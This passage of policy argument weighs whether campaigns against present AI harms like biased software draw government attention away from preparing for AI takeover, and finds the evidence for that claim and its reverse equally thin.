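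The reverse objection, that campaigns against present harms such as biased software keep governments from preparing for an AI takeover, relies on the same assumption about limited attention as the original one. Anyone who denies that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms would need further evidence to raise it. The evidence for the reverse objection is no better than for the original. American legislatures considered far more bills on present harms than on catastrophic ones in 2024 and 2025, but nobody has shown that this took time legislators would otherwise have spent on catastrophic harms.
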